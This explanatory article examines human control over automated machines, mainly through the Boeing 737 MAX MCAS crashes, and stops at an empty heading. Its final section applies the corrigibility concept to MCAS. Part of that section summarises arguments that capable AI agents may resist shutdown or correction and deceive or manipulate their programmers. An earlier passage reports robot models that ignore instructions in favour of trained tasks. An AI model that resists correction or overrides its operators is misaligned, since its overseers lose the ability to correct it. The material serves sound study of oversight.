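# Human control over AI systems that act on the physical world, and how an operator can be cut out of their decisions

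## How a machine that senses and acts takes commands from a person

Aircraft, cars, ships, factory robots and some doors contain software that reads sensors and moves the machine without waiting for a person. Most also have an operator, the person in charge while the machine runs, such as a pilot, a driver, a plant operator or a remote supervisor watching a screen. The software usually does what the operator commands. Hard cases arise when the sensors indicate a danger and the software, to prevent it, does something other than what the operator commanded. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight software overrode its pilots' commands.

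These machines range from simple automation to robots that take written instructions through a language model. With any of them, a person can lose control of the machine even when there is a good reason for its action.

### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of three functions (sensing, decision-making and intervention). Its stock example is a thermostat that keeps an office within 2°C of 20°C. The loop can be split more finely. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the air. From this measurement, the machine estimates that the room is too cold. A rule turns the estimate into a decision to heat, and an actuator, the part that does the physical work, carries out the decision. The room warms up, the thermometer measures it again, and the loop repeats. The controller is the part of the machine that turns sensor readings and commands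 into physical action.

The estimate hardly differs from the reading in a thermostat, but it does in most machines. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, call the estimate a "process model" and use an airliner's brakes as an example. The brake controller has to start braking by itself after landing, but no sensor directly measures whether the plane has landed. Switches in the landing gear can register weight on the wheels, and the controller has to infer from such readings that the plane is down. That inference can be wrong even when every switch works as designed. Leveson and Thomas designed their method to also catch accidents of this kind, in which no component has failed.

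A protective function is a part of the controller that acts by itself to prevent a harm it infers from its sensors. A false intervention is when it acts but the danger does not exist.

The operator also runs a control loop, with eyes and instruments as sensors and a mental picture as the estimate. Leveson and Thomas draw the two loops stacked, with the flight crew at the top, the aircraft's automation below it, and the physical aircraft at the bottom. Commands go down and reports come up, so the crew controls the automation, which controls the aircraft. The drawing shows only what each level can send, and to whom. Leveson and Thomas warn that "a control structure does not assume obedience," and much of their method consists of asking what happens when a command has no effect or the wrong one.

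Newer robots fit the same loop less closely. A vision-language-action model is a trained network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, outputs movements, then repeats with new images. It has no separate estimate or rule that an engineer could read and correct.

### A door in a laboratory

In this invented example, a laboratory has one door, which opens onto a corridor where other people work. When a gas sensor in the laboratory reads above a set limit, a controller shuts the door and switches on a magnetic lock. One afternoon this happens while the technician in charge is inside. She believes the sensor is faulty and presses "open", but the door stays shut.

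The controller and the technician each have information that the other lacks. The controller compares one reading with one limit. It has no second sensor and no record of how the first has performed, and nothing in its program represents a person in the room. The technician knows that the same sensor gave a false alarm the week before, and she sees no open gas bottle and smells nothing. But she does not know the concentration, and some dangerous gases have no smell.

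The sealed door protects the people in the corridor only if the gas is real, and in that case it shuts the technician in with the gas.

The magnet holds the door shut only while current flows, so if someone cuts the power, anyone can push it open, whether or not there is gas. The power switch is in the corridor, on the far side of the door.

An override is a command from the operator that takes precedence over the machine's own action. The technician's "open" button is not an override, because the controller can keep the door shut even when she presses it.

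### Where a person can enter the loop

A person can act on such a machine at four points. The earliest is long before the machine acts, when someone chooses its settings, such as the gas limit at which the door seals. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking happens too fast for anyone in the car to correct it, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand still shapes what the car does. The paper counts this as involvement only if the person can observe how the system behaves and change the setting afterwards. Otherwise, the choice is just part of the design. The person who controls the settings may also not be the one who later needs that control. For example, a safety officer may have set the gas limit, and the technician may never have seen it.

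A person can also command the machine directly. Normally, the door opens only when the technician presses "open". Baum and Laux call this type of human contribution a "gate" because the process cannot continue without it. The car in their example likewise changes lanes only after the driver confirms.

Countering an action is different, even when it uses the same button. The door sealed without anyone's approval, and the technician pressed "open" afterwards to reverse a process already under way. Here the person is what Baum and Laux call a "switch", able to redirect the process but not necessary for it to run. They point out that on a familiar scale of automation levels, this difference appears as just one more small step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the operator doesn't respond because they are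 distracted, confused or have fainted, a level 5 machine does nothing but a level 6 machine goes ahead.

Finally, a person can cut the power or the communication link. This stops the controller from acting without changing its rule, so it works even when the rule is wrong. Any device or command that ends the controller's action is a stop control, including a switch that disconnects a single function and leaves the rest running. Whether cutting the power helps depends on whether the machine then comes to rest in a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave it without it causing harm. The laboratory door opens when it loses power, but a car that loses power at speed may not come to rest safely.

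### Ways an operator can lose the machine

A button on the wall gives an operator little guarantee of control over a machine. The operator can be cut out of the decision in at least six ways between pressing the button and the machine moving, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A controller can receive a person's command and still reject it because of a sensor reading, as when the gas reading blocks the technician's "open" command. Leveson and Thomas describe a real landing in which something similar happened. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until its inputs indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, the software's conditions for "on the ground" were not met, and the pilots could not turn the reversers on.

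A machine can also carry out a command and then reverse it. Suppose the door had opened for the technician, but the controller sealed it again two seconds later because the sensor still read high. Re-engagement is the return of an automatic function after the operator has countered it, without a new decision by the operator. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) cites the 737 MAX as automation that failed to defer to people, because it kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it. The operator may find this harder to recognise than a flat refusal, since each press of the button seems to work.

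Many machines alter or limit a person's command as they carry it out. For example, when a pilot presses steadily on the brake pedal and the brake controller detects a skid, the controller pulses the brakes instead of applying steady pressure. Few pilots would object to this, but Leveson and Thomas still make the crew responsible for monitoring the braking and disabling the controller if it malfunctions. They note that the crew can do this only if a signal alerts them to the controller's faults.

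How much a controller may reshape is a matter of its authority: how far, how fast and for how long a controller or a person can move the machine, and whose input wins in a conflict. Designers can make authority a number. In the simplest kind of blend, the actuator receives

α × (human input) + (1 − α) × (machine input),

so that α = 1 leaves everything to the human and α = 0 leaves everything to the machine. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which reports field experiments with a vessel that can steer itself, uses a blending factor with these same end points and shared steering in between. Its blend guarantees the human at least 50% of the authority and rises to full override. (Presumably the guarantee applies once someone takes the joystick, since at α = 0 the vessel steers automatically.)

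*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes how methods of dividing authority between a remote operator and a robot's software have changed. Early systems switched between manual and automatic control, often once the software was confident about what the operator intended. More recent ones continuously adjust how much weight each side gets, for instance according to contact force or distance to an obstacle, so the operator may not have a fixed share of control. The paper also notes that the person and the controller can end up working against each other if the software does not try to infer intent.

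When a robot has a learned controller, a command may influence what it does without determining it. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models in simulated scenes where the models had already learned certain tasks. They gave the models fifty new tasks that the robot could physically have carried out in those same scenes. The best model, π0.5, touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of trials and the object from its old training task in 65.6%. It completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one, which nobody had asked for, in 60.9%.

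Two further tests by Fang and colleagues suggest why. With no instruction at all, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the standard tasks, so the sight of the scene was often enough to set off the trained behaviour. When the researchers removed the old object from one group of scenes, the three models' average success rate on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports the same pattern: a model that has learned to rely on a visual cue follows it even when the instruction conflicts with it. These tests deliberately look for the weakness, using instructions that the training had barely covered, so they don't show how often a robot at work would ignore its operator. The model can ignore an instruction without any protective function being involved, because nothing guarantees the instruction any weight among the model's inputs.

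A command can be lost before it reaches the controller. Leveson and Thomas trace a command to a remotely piloted aircraft from a button on a console, through an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, to a receiver on board. If any part of that path breaks, the command doesn't reach the aircraft. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine does when commands stop. The vessel in *Foundation models on the bridge* returns to fully autonomous control if the signal drops out partway through a handover, so the operator loses their share of the steering.

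Finally, the machine may act without anyone telling the person. Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software followed a rule for substituting a better-placed missile and fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about the rule. If the pilot had known, he could have called off the test. The software also reshaped his command, so the six ways can overlap.

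### Control on paper and control in time

A person has nominal control if they formally have the right or the means to intervene, and effective control if they can change the outcome in the time available. The technician has nominal control because she is in charge of the laboratory, there is a button marked "open", and there is a switch that would release the lock. She lacks effective control because none of these gets her out of the room.

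The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a post by the engineer John McDermid, says that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. Skill fades when people rarely use it. McDermid adds that the knowledge should come from a source other than the system, since otherwise the human may just click "OK" on whatever the machine proposes. The technician's memory of last week's false alarm is such a source, but a display inside the room that repeated the sensor's reading would not be.

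Control can fail because of the person or because of the means of intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act (with permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation) from whether an intervention is available that would address the risk at that moment. The technician has permission and some understanding, but no intervention within reach. A colleague in the corridor beside the power switch would have the means to open the door in a second, but would not know whether there was gas behind it.

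*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes Sterz and colleagues, who say that oversight is effective if and only if the person has "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". In the laboratory, a door separates the causal power from most of the epistemic access, meaning the relevant knowledge, so an intercom might improve human control more than a second button would.

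Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Command over a particular machine is at most a means to that. Suppose the gas is real and the colleague cuts the power. The door opens, as the technician commanded, but the gas then reaches the corridor, which neither of them wanted. In the broader sense they have lost control of the situation, even though they controlled the door.

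## How flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX overruled its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX began carrying airline passengers in May 2017. By March 2019 two of them had crashed, killing all 346 people on board, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In both accidents a function in the flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading, while the pilots tried to raise it. The day before the first crash, MCAS had also pushed the nose down on a different crew flying that aircraft, and they landed safely.

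### Why Boeing added MCAS

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX is a new version of an older 737 with larger engines. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing tested the early design and found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added MCAS, an extension of software that already trimmed the aircraft.

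The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pushing or pulling the control column moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the stabilizer's rear edge. An electric motor can also tilt the whole stabilizer. Pilots use this to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose in place.

When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down, so a pilot had to pull harder on the control column to raise the nose any further. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report on the second crash, describes this heavier column as one of the cues pilots could use to recognise an approaching stall.

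### What switched it on and how far it moved the tail

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and landing, were fully retracted. The angle-of-attack reading also had to exceed a threshold, which varied with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.

The MAX has two flight control computers, each of which reads the angle of attack from a vane on its own side of the plane. Only one computer at a time can send MCAS commands to the stabilizer, and the two normally alternate from flight to flight. MCAS therefore depended on a single vane during each flight, and if that vane failed, it did not use the correct reading from the other side.

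MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27° per second. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, this is the rate for flight with the flaps extended, three times the rate for flaps up, although MCAS worked only with the flaps up. One activation on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, a change of 2.5° out of a full range of about 17°.

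During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. It had designed the function for medium speeds, later extended it to low speeds, and revised it again in March 2016 to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. Slow air pushes less on the tail, so the stabilizer has to tilt further to have the same effect.

Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), published on a specialist blog, claims that when Boeing assessed the effects of a malfunction, it assumed in all cases that the stabilizer would move at most 0.6 units, about a quarter of how far it moved in those nine seconds. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB report, which says that pilots tried the revised MCAS in a motion simulator and that Boeing then left the system's hazard rating unchanged. Either way, the larger movement made a malfunction harder to handle, according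 to a report on the Indonesian investigation of the first crash by ThePrint, an Indian news site.

### What a pilot could do against it

Pilots naturally pull back on the column when the nose falls. On earlier 737s, this also stops the stabilizer from tilting nose-down, because a switch under the column interrupts any electrical command to move it that way. That switch would have defeated MCAS, which was designed to tilt the stabilizer nose-down while a pilot was pulling up. Boeing therefore changed the switching on the first officer's side so that it no longer interrupted MCAS. A MAX pilot could still counter MCAS with the elevators, but couldn't stop it by pulling back on the column.

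Pilots could interrupt MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on either control wheel. MCAS stopped immediately, and the stabilizer moved as the pilot commanded. But five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS acted again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau traces this rule to an assumption that crews would use the switches to bring the aircraft completely back into trim. Presumably a high reading after that would have meant that the aircraft was approaching a stall again, so it would have made sense for MCAS to respond again.

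With a failed vane, the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, so MCAS did not return the stabilizer to its original position as it would have after a real high angle of attack had passed. The pilot's own trim input reset MCAS, which allowed it to activate again. If the pilot had trimmed only part of the way back, the next activation began with the airplane already trimmed too far nose-down.

The console between the pilots also had two stabilizer trim cutout switches. Setting either one to CUTOUT removed power from the trim motor. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which used the same motor. The pilots could then move the stabilizer only by hand, using wheels connected to it by cables. Moving the stabilizer one unit takes about 15 turns of the wheel, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau notes that the effort can be greater in some flight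 conditions.

The cutout switches cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer, leaving the stabilizer where it is. If the crew trims the aircraft before using them, it flies level almost by itself. If they cut the power while the stabilizer is still far out of position, they have to hold the nose up by force until they can wind the stabilizer back.

### Two flights of one Lion Air aircraft

In October 2018 mechanics fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the aircraft's next flight, on 28 October, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. At take-off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the entire flight. The airspeed and altitude readings on the left side were also lower than those on the right, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack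 to correct both.

After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and this cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he returned them to normal, the problem came back almost immediately, so he set them to CUTOUT again and the crew trimmed with the hand wheels for the rest of the flight. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS.

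The pilots did this without having heard of MCAS. A summary of the Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), calls it an "undisclosed" system. But they had trimmed against each movement, so the stabilizer was presumably not far out of position when they cut the power. The captain also briefly restored the power, which was a good test because it showed which system was responsible.

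After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the control feel. The entry in the aircraft's log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault.

The next morning another crew took the aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The vane readings again differed by about 20°, and the stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed it down again.

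The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, though they had no way of knowing why. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

The two crews had the same aircraft, the same fault and the same switches. For most of those six minutes, the crew of flight 610 successfully countered each MCAS activation, and the aircraft would probably have stayed up as long as they kept trimming fully. But this took one pilot's attention every few seconds while the column shook and the instruments disagreed, and the software did not limit how many times MCAS could activate.

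### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on the MAX. In it, the agency described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines' records show that the revised manual applied to the aircraft that flew as flight 302 on 10 March 2019.

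Shortly after that aircraft left the ground at Addis Ababa, the reading from its left vane jumped to 74.5° within a second, 59° above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started. The autopilot engaged on his third attempt and stayed on for 32 seconds. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but the crew was retracting the flaps, and four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, all the conditions for MCAS to act were met.

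The table lists the stabilizer's position at different times, as captured by the flight recorder and reported by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The take-off setting was 5.6 units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS acts for nine seconds | 2.1 |
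| 05:40:14 | Captain trims up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; captain cuts it short and trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew sets the cutout switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down again, without effect | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Switches back to normal; crew makes two brief trim inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for about five seconds | 1.0 |

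After the second activation, the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed at once. The switches worked, as the row for 05:40:43 shows. But the captain had reversed only the nose-down trim from the second activation. Nearly all the trim from the first remained, and the crew had just switched off the motor that could have removed it.

For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The nose rose when both pulled and sank when one of them stopped. The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said that it wasn't, tried the hand wheel, and said the same a few seconds later. Returning the trim to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel.

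Excessive speed made matters worse, as the engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight. From 05:41:21 the aircraft was above its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The false reading contributed to this by making the left and right airspeeds disagree, which led the flight management computer to stop sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert about this, though they could still have pulled the thrust levers back by hand.

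The captain said that the pitch was "not enough" and, seconds later, "Put them up". The recorder then picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. With the power back on, both the crew and MCAS could use the electric trim again. The crew briefly pressed the trim switches twice. About five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The pilots pulled back, but the nose kept falling. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau puts the force they used at up to 110 pounds in its summary and up to 180 pounds in its history of the flight. The recording ends at 05:43:44, with the aircraft at 500 knots and more than 40° nose-down. All 157 people on board died.

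In theory, the crew could still have recovered the aircraft in the last half-minute. Pressing the trim switches overrode MCAS immediately, so a pilot who held them down long enough could have brought the stabilizer back and then cut power to the trim motor again. The crew would have had to know this and do it while both pilots pulled with all their strength to keep the aircraft from diving.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

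Before certification, manufacturers rate the severity of each possible failure, and the rating determines how strict the design requirements are. The NTSB found that Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" rating covers improbable failures that might reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload.

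This rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately use the trim to relieve any heavy force on the column, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. According to ThePrint, one underlying assumption was that they would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more.

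Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, including the rule on overriding automatic systems. According to one FAA guide, manufacturers should not expect heavy control forces to last long, because the pilot will immediately trim them away. The Ethiopian crew had to hold against such forces for more than two minutes, and their electric trim was not working for most of that time.

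Boeing tested the assumptions on pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the simulated stabilizer at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS activation. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the cause of the movement. A failed vane would also have set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to the movement regardless of its cause.

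A false high reading from a vane was an obvious way for MCAS to go wrong, and it also sets off cockpit alerts. The simulator tests showed that pilots can handle a stabilizer that moves by itself when nothing else is wrong, but they didn't show whether pilots can handle it along with those alerts. Each alert has its own checklist, and the crew has to decide which one comes first. The crews on the three flights where the failure occurred responded in three different ways, and the NTSB concluded that none of the responses matched the assumptions, including that of the crew that landed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, spoke of a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed and how crews react.

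Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer", a known failure with a memorised procedure that ends with the cutout switches. But MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently, pausing after about ten seconds or as soon as a pilot trimmed. Older 737s also have software that turns the trim wheel by itself in manual flight, so a wheel that moved for a few seconds may not have looked like a failure.

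ThePrint, citing a submission by the NTSB, reported that Boeing's engineers had considered whether repeated activations called for a redesign, and that the company decided they did not because pilots would be able to respond. Satcom Guru argues that repeated malfunction should have been rated hazardous, or catastrophic when combined with false air data and stall warnings. It argues that even a hazardous rating would have led Boeing to use a second processor, already built into the flight control computer, to check the first.

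The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that can accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond quickly. It wanted this for every type of US-certified airliner because other manufacturers might have made the same assumptions.

### Crews, maintenance and training

Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). They listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they saw Boeing as the catalyst of a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. The maintenance failures are the clearest of these. Someone fitted a faulty sensor, and a fuller log entry on 28 October might have kept the aircraft on the ground the next day.

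The Ethiopian report is more one-sided. It gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Its ten contributing factors all concern the design of MCAS and Boeing's mistaken expectations of pilots, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

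The American and French investigators who took part generally agreed about the role of MCAS but complained that the report hardly examined the crew. The Lion Air pilots had known nothing of MCAS, but the Ethiopian crew flew four months after the FAA's directive, and Aviation Week notes that the report does little to explain why they were not better prepared. The French agency, the BEA, concentrated on the 75 seconds between the start of the stick shaker and the first activation of MCAS. It objected that the report mentions shortcomings in the crew's actions without analysing how training and experience might explain them, Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* reported.

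The disagreement became public when the Ethiopian bureau left the American comments out of its final report. The NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step, and the NTSB (2023) raised further objections to several of the findings. The cause of the vane's failure is also disputed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau points to electrical and flight-control faults in the months before the crash, and argues that a bird strike, the rival explanation, could not account for them. The cause hardly matters for the design of MCAS, because either a bird strike or a bad connection would have given the system one false reading with nothing to check it against.

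The criticism of the crew is partly justified. The captain had over 8,000 hours of flying experience, 103 of them on the MAX, but the first officer had only 361 hours in total. The captain's training on the differences between the MAX and the previous 737 was a computer course. The crew left the thrust high, cut power to the electric trim before the aircraft was in trim, and switched it on again despite the directive.

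The Ethiopian Airlines pilots found the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived. When they turned the power back on, the hand wheel had not worked and they were tiring. Under the directive they were supposed to leave the power off, but by then the electric motor was probably the only means they had of moving the stabilizer. Better training might well have saved them, mostly by getting them to slow down and to trim fully before they touched the switches. But it would have taught pilots to work around a stop control that disabled their best means of recovery.

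In a report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the committee's Democratic staff blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months.

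### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and Boeing rewrote MCAS. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS now turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is always limited to movements that pilots can override with the control column.

Comparing the sensors would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, where the vanes differed by 20° or 59°. The drawback is that an aircraft with one bad vane flies without MCAS's protection, but this seems minor because airliners rarely come near a stall. If a false reading still gets through, MCAS pushes the nose down only once, and the crew can hold it up by pulling back on the control column, which most pilots would do first.

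These changes make it much less likely that a crew will need the cutout switches because of MCAS. But the switches still turn off both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, so a pilot who uses them against some other fault in the automatic trim has to move the stabilizer by hand.

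## Why a safety purpose does not show that people keep control

Boeing had a sound reason for adding MCAS to the 737 MAX, but someone who knew only that reason would not have known that MCAS could push the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it.

A function's safety rationale is the harm its designers want it to prevent. A control-seizing outcome is one in which the machine's input, rather than the operator's, decides what happens. Engineers can state the rationale before the machine has run. The outcome depends on what the machine does when the operator's commands conflict with its own input, so determining it requires tracing those commands through the design or testing them.

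### Purpose and outcome can come apart

MCAS had a safety purpose, yet it took control away from the pilots. The stick shaker on the same aircraft has much the same purpose but leaves the pilots in control. The false readings set it off too, and it may have misled the crews. But it did not move the tail, so a pilot who judged the warning false could keep flying.

A machine can also take over without protecting anyone. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the robot model π0.5 often carried out a task from its training instead of the one in its instructions. Nobody had designed it to do this, and there was no danger to prevent.

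Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen. It is mostly for convenience, not safety, and the driver keeps control because braking switches it off.

Designers who focus on a system's safety purpose can fail to notice that it takes control away from people. University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), a blog post written after the two crashes, suggests that Boeing may never have thought of MCAS as an autonomous system. MCAS was in effect autonomous, because it responded to an apparent stall without involving the pilots. Boeing intended it to keep working even when a pilot pulled back on the column, but assumed that pilots could easily counter an unwanted activation, so it probably did not think it was taking control away from them.

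The rationale is even less relevant when a sensor fails. Preventing stalls is a good reason to have MCAS, but not a reason to lower the nose of an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall. The crashes don't show that this purpose was a pretext, though. Even if Boeing built MCAS for the reasons it gave, one can still conclude that the pilots lost control because of it.

### What corrigibility means

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They expect that capable systems will not do this by default, because an agent will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. It therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change the goal, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

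They list four things that a corrigible system must do at the very least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

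The list does not include whether the system's goal is good. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent with the well-meant goal of maximising the inner satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. Soares and colleagues argue that the agent would be interested in whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist attempts to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

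The definition is still in use. Nayebi (2026) restates it for a workshop on machine ethics and describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying all human values, because it only requires that people can correct, change or shut down a system that goes wrong.

### Was MCAS incorrigible?

One argument holds that MCAS was a real-life failure of corrigibility, years before anyone had to worry about AI systems resisting shutdown. MCAS lowered the plane's nose when the angle of attack was too high, which is normally the pilot's job. This would have been harmless if the pilots had been able to take over whenever they needed to.

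Cruise control, for example, tolerates the driver's corrections. It disengages as soon as the driver brakes. If the driver accelerates, it lets the car speed up and returns to the set speed only after the driver releases the pedal. In the MAX, pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS, and using the trim switches stopped it only until five seconds after the pilot released them. On this argument, MCAS should have tolerated the pilots' corrections instead of working against them.

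The comparison with cruise control is slightly unfair. Cruise control can yield without defeating its purpose, since a driver who brakes no longer wants the set speed, but MCAS would have been useless if it had yielded to a pilot pulling back on the control column. However, this difference doesn't explain why MCAS activated again after a pilot had trimmed against it, because trimming is a separate and deliberate command.

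A more basic objection is that MCAS had no model of its pilots and no aim of resisting them. It compared a reading with a threshold and moved the stabilizer. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make a simple agent shut down when someone presses a button. They study the problems that arise once an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or persuading its programmers not to press it. MCAS could do none of this, and it hardly counts as an agent in their sense.

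This objection is right about the cause. MCAS persisted because of rules that Boeing's engineers had written, not because the software had an incentive to persist, so rewriting the rules was enough to fix it. An agent with a reason to resist might find a way around the new rules. But it made no difference to the pilots whether an incentive or a timer produced the opposing force.

The pilots could stop MCAS, briefly with the trim switches and indefinitely with the cutout switches. If the first requirement means only that the system must not prevent people from turning it off, MCAS met it. The fourth requirement, read with pilots in mind, is harder to meet. The cutout switches kept working, but they became a worse remedy each time MCAS moved the stabilizer and the crew didn't fully reverse the movement, because they also cut off the electric trim.

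The hardest objection to answer is that all four requirements are about programmers. Boeing corrected MCAS by writing new software, and nothing in the old version interfered with the change. By the 2015 definition, MCAS was therefore corrigible, or at least not incorrigible.

Other descriptions of corrigibility are less strict about who does the correcting. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes corrigible agents as having no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. Wilbin's summary of an interview with the researcher Max Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that obeys the humans in charge, proactively reports things that might be going wrong, and keeps those humans "in the driver's seat". During a flight, the humans in charge are the pilots. MCAS would satisfy MIRI's description because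 it had no incentives of any kind, but it plainly fails Wilbin's.

So MCAS was not incorrigible in the original sense. "Corrigible" is a useful term for a system that lets its operators or makers correct it or switch it off without resisting, as long as we specify which group we mean. Before the crashes, the MAX was corrigible to Boeing but only partly corrigible to its pilots.

A check added for safety could also stop a machine's makers from correcting it. Many machines check a remote software update before they install it. If that check examined what the new code does and rejected any version that weakened a protective function, the makers could no longer correct the function when it was faulty.

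### Was MCAS aligned?

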